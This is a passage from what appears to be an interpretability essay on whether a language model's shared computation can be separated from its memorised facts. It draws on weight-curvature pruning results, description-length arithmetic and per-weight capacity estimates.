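If machinery and contents use different weights, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried this with OLMo-2 7B. They split weight matrices into rank-one pieces and estimated how sharply the loss responds to changes in each piece, averaged over many texts. Pieces that many inputs share score highly, while a piece that matters for only a few inputs has little effect on the average. In three late layers, they kept the highest-scoring pieces and removed the rest:

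| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on the less common types of fact. It fell by 78% on companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities. This is good evidence that facts are partly separate from the machinery that tasks share, but the edit also damaged arithmetic. In one example, the edited model set out every step of a word problem correctly and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate with machinery that few other tasks use, in which case rarely used weights contain machinery as well as facts.

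*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports another obstacle, found while trying to cut networks down to chosen skills. Features are spread across many components, so it is difficult to move the ones for a single task into a smaller network. A clear conceptual division may not correspond to separate groups of weights.

### Whether an account of the machinery describes the network

By the strict standard of description length, an account of only the machinery is incomplete. The same account fits all 3^1,500, or about 10^716, ways to assign three sports to 1,500 athletes. It describes a type of network, and a complete description must also include each athlete's sport.

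The description can be shorter if the reader already has the facts. Suppose the network gives the right sport for 86% of athletes and the reader owns a sports almanac. Marking which answers are wrong takes about 0.58 bits per athlete, and stating which wrong answer the network gives takes another 0.14 on average. The total is 0.72 bits, compared with 1.58 without the almanac. Those 0.72 bits record the network's mistakes, which no reference book contains.

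Lillicrap and Kording suggested dividing a description into compact principles and incompressible data. Their principles were the training recipe, and their data were everything the network trained on. Interpretability researchers can make the same division inside the finished network, with the machinery as the principles and the stored facts as the data. This leaves far less data to state, since a 7-billion-weight model holds a few gigabytes of facts at most, while its training text may take up terabytes. Describing the machinery also explains how the network uses a stored fact, which the recipe doesn't, but neither version makes the facts any shorter to state.

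### Spare precision and noise

Some of the uncovered part is spare precision in the weights, which holds neither machinery nor useful content. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, the measured capacity rose by only 0.3 bits per weight, so nearly all of the extra bits stored nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li reduced trained models to 8 bits per weight without losing any facts, though at 4 bits the capacity fell from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. A description that only has to preserve behaviour can omit the spare bits.

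Removing some stored information can improve a network's accuracy on new images. Merullo and colleagues trained an image network on photographs of which a tenth had random labels, and the network memorised most of the wrong labels. After they removed the low-scoring pieces from two layers, the network gave the memorised label for 3.5% of the randomly labelled photographs, down from 81.6%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 71.7%.

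These figures give a rough budget for a 7-billion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight. If the results for small models carry over, 8 of the 16 bits are spare, and facts account for at most about 2 of the other 8. Much of the remaining 6 may reflect inefficient storage rather than machinery, since the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies had little to learn except facts and still stored only 2 bits in each 8-bit weight. A better code could remove this inefficiency, but the losses at 4 bits show that rounding the weights does not.
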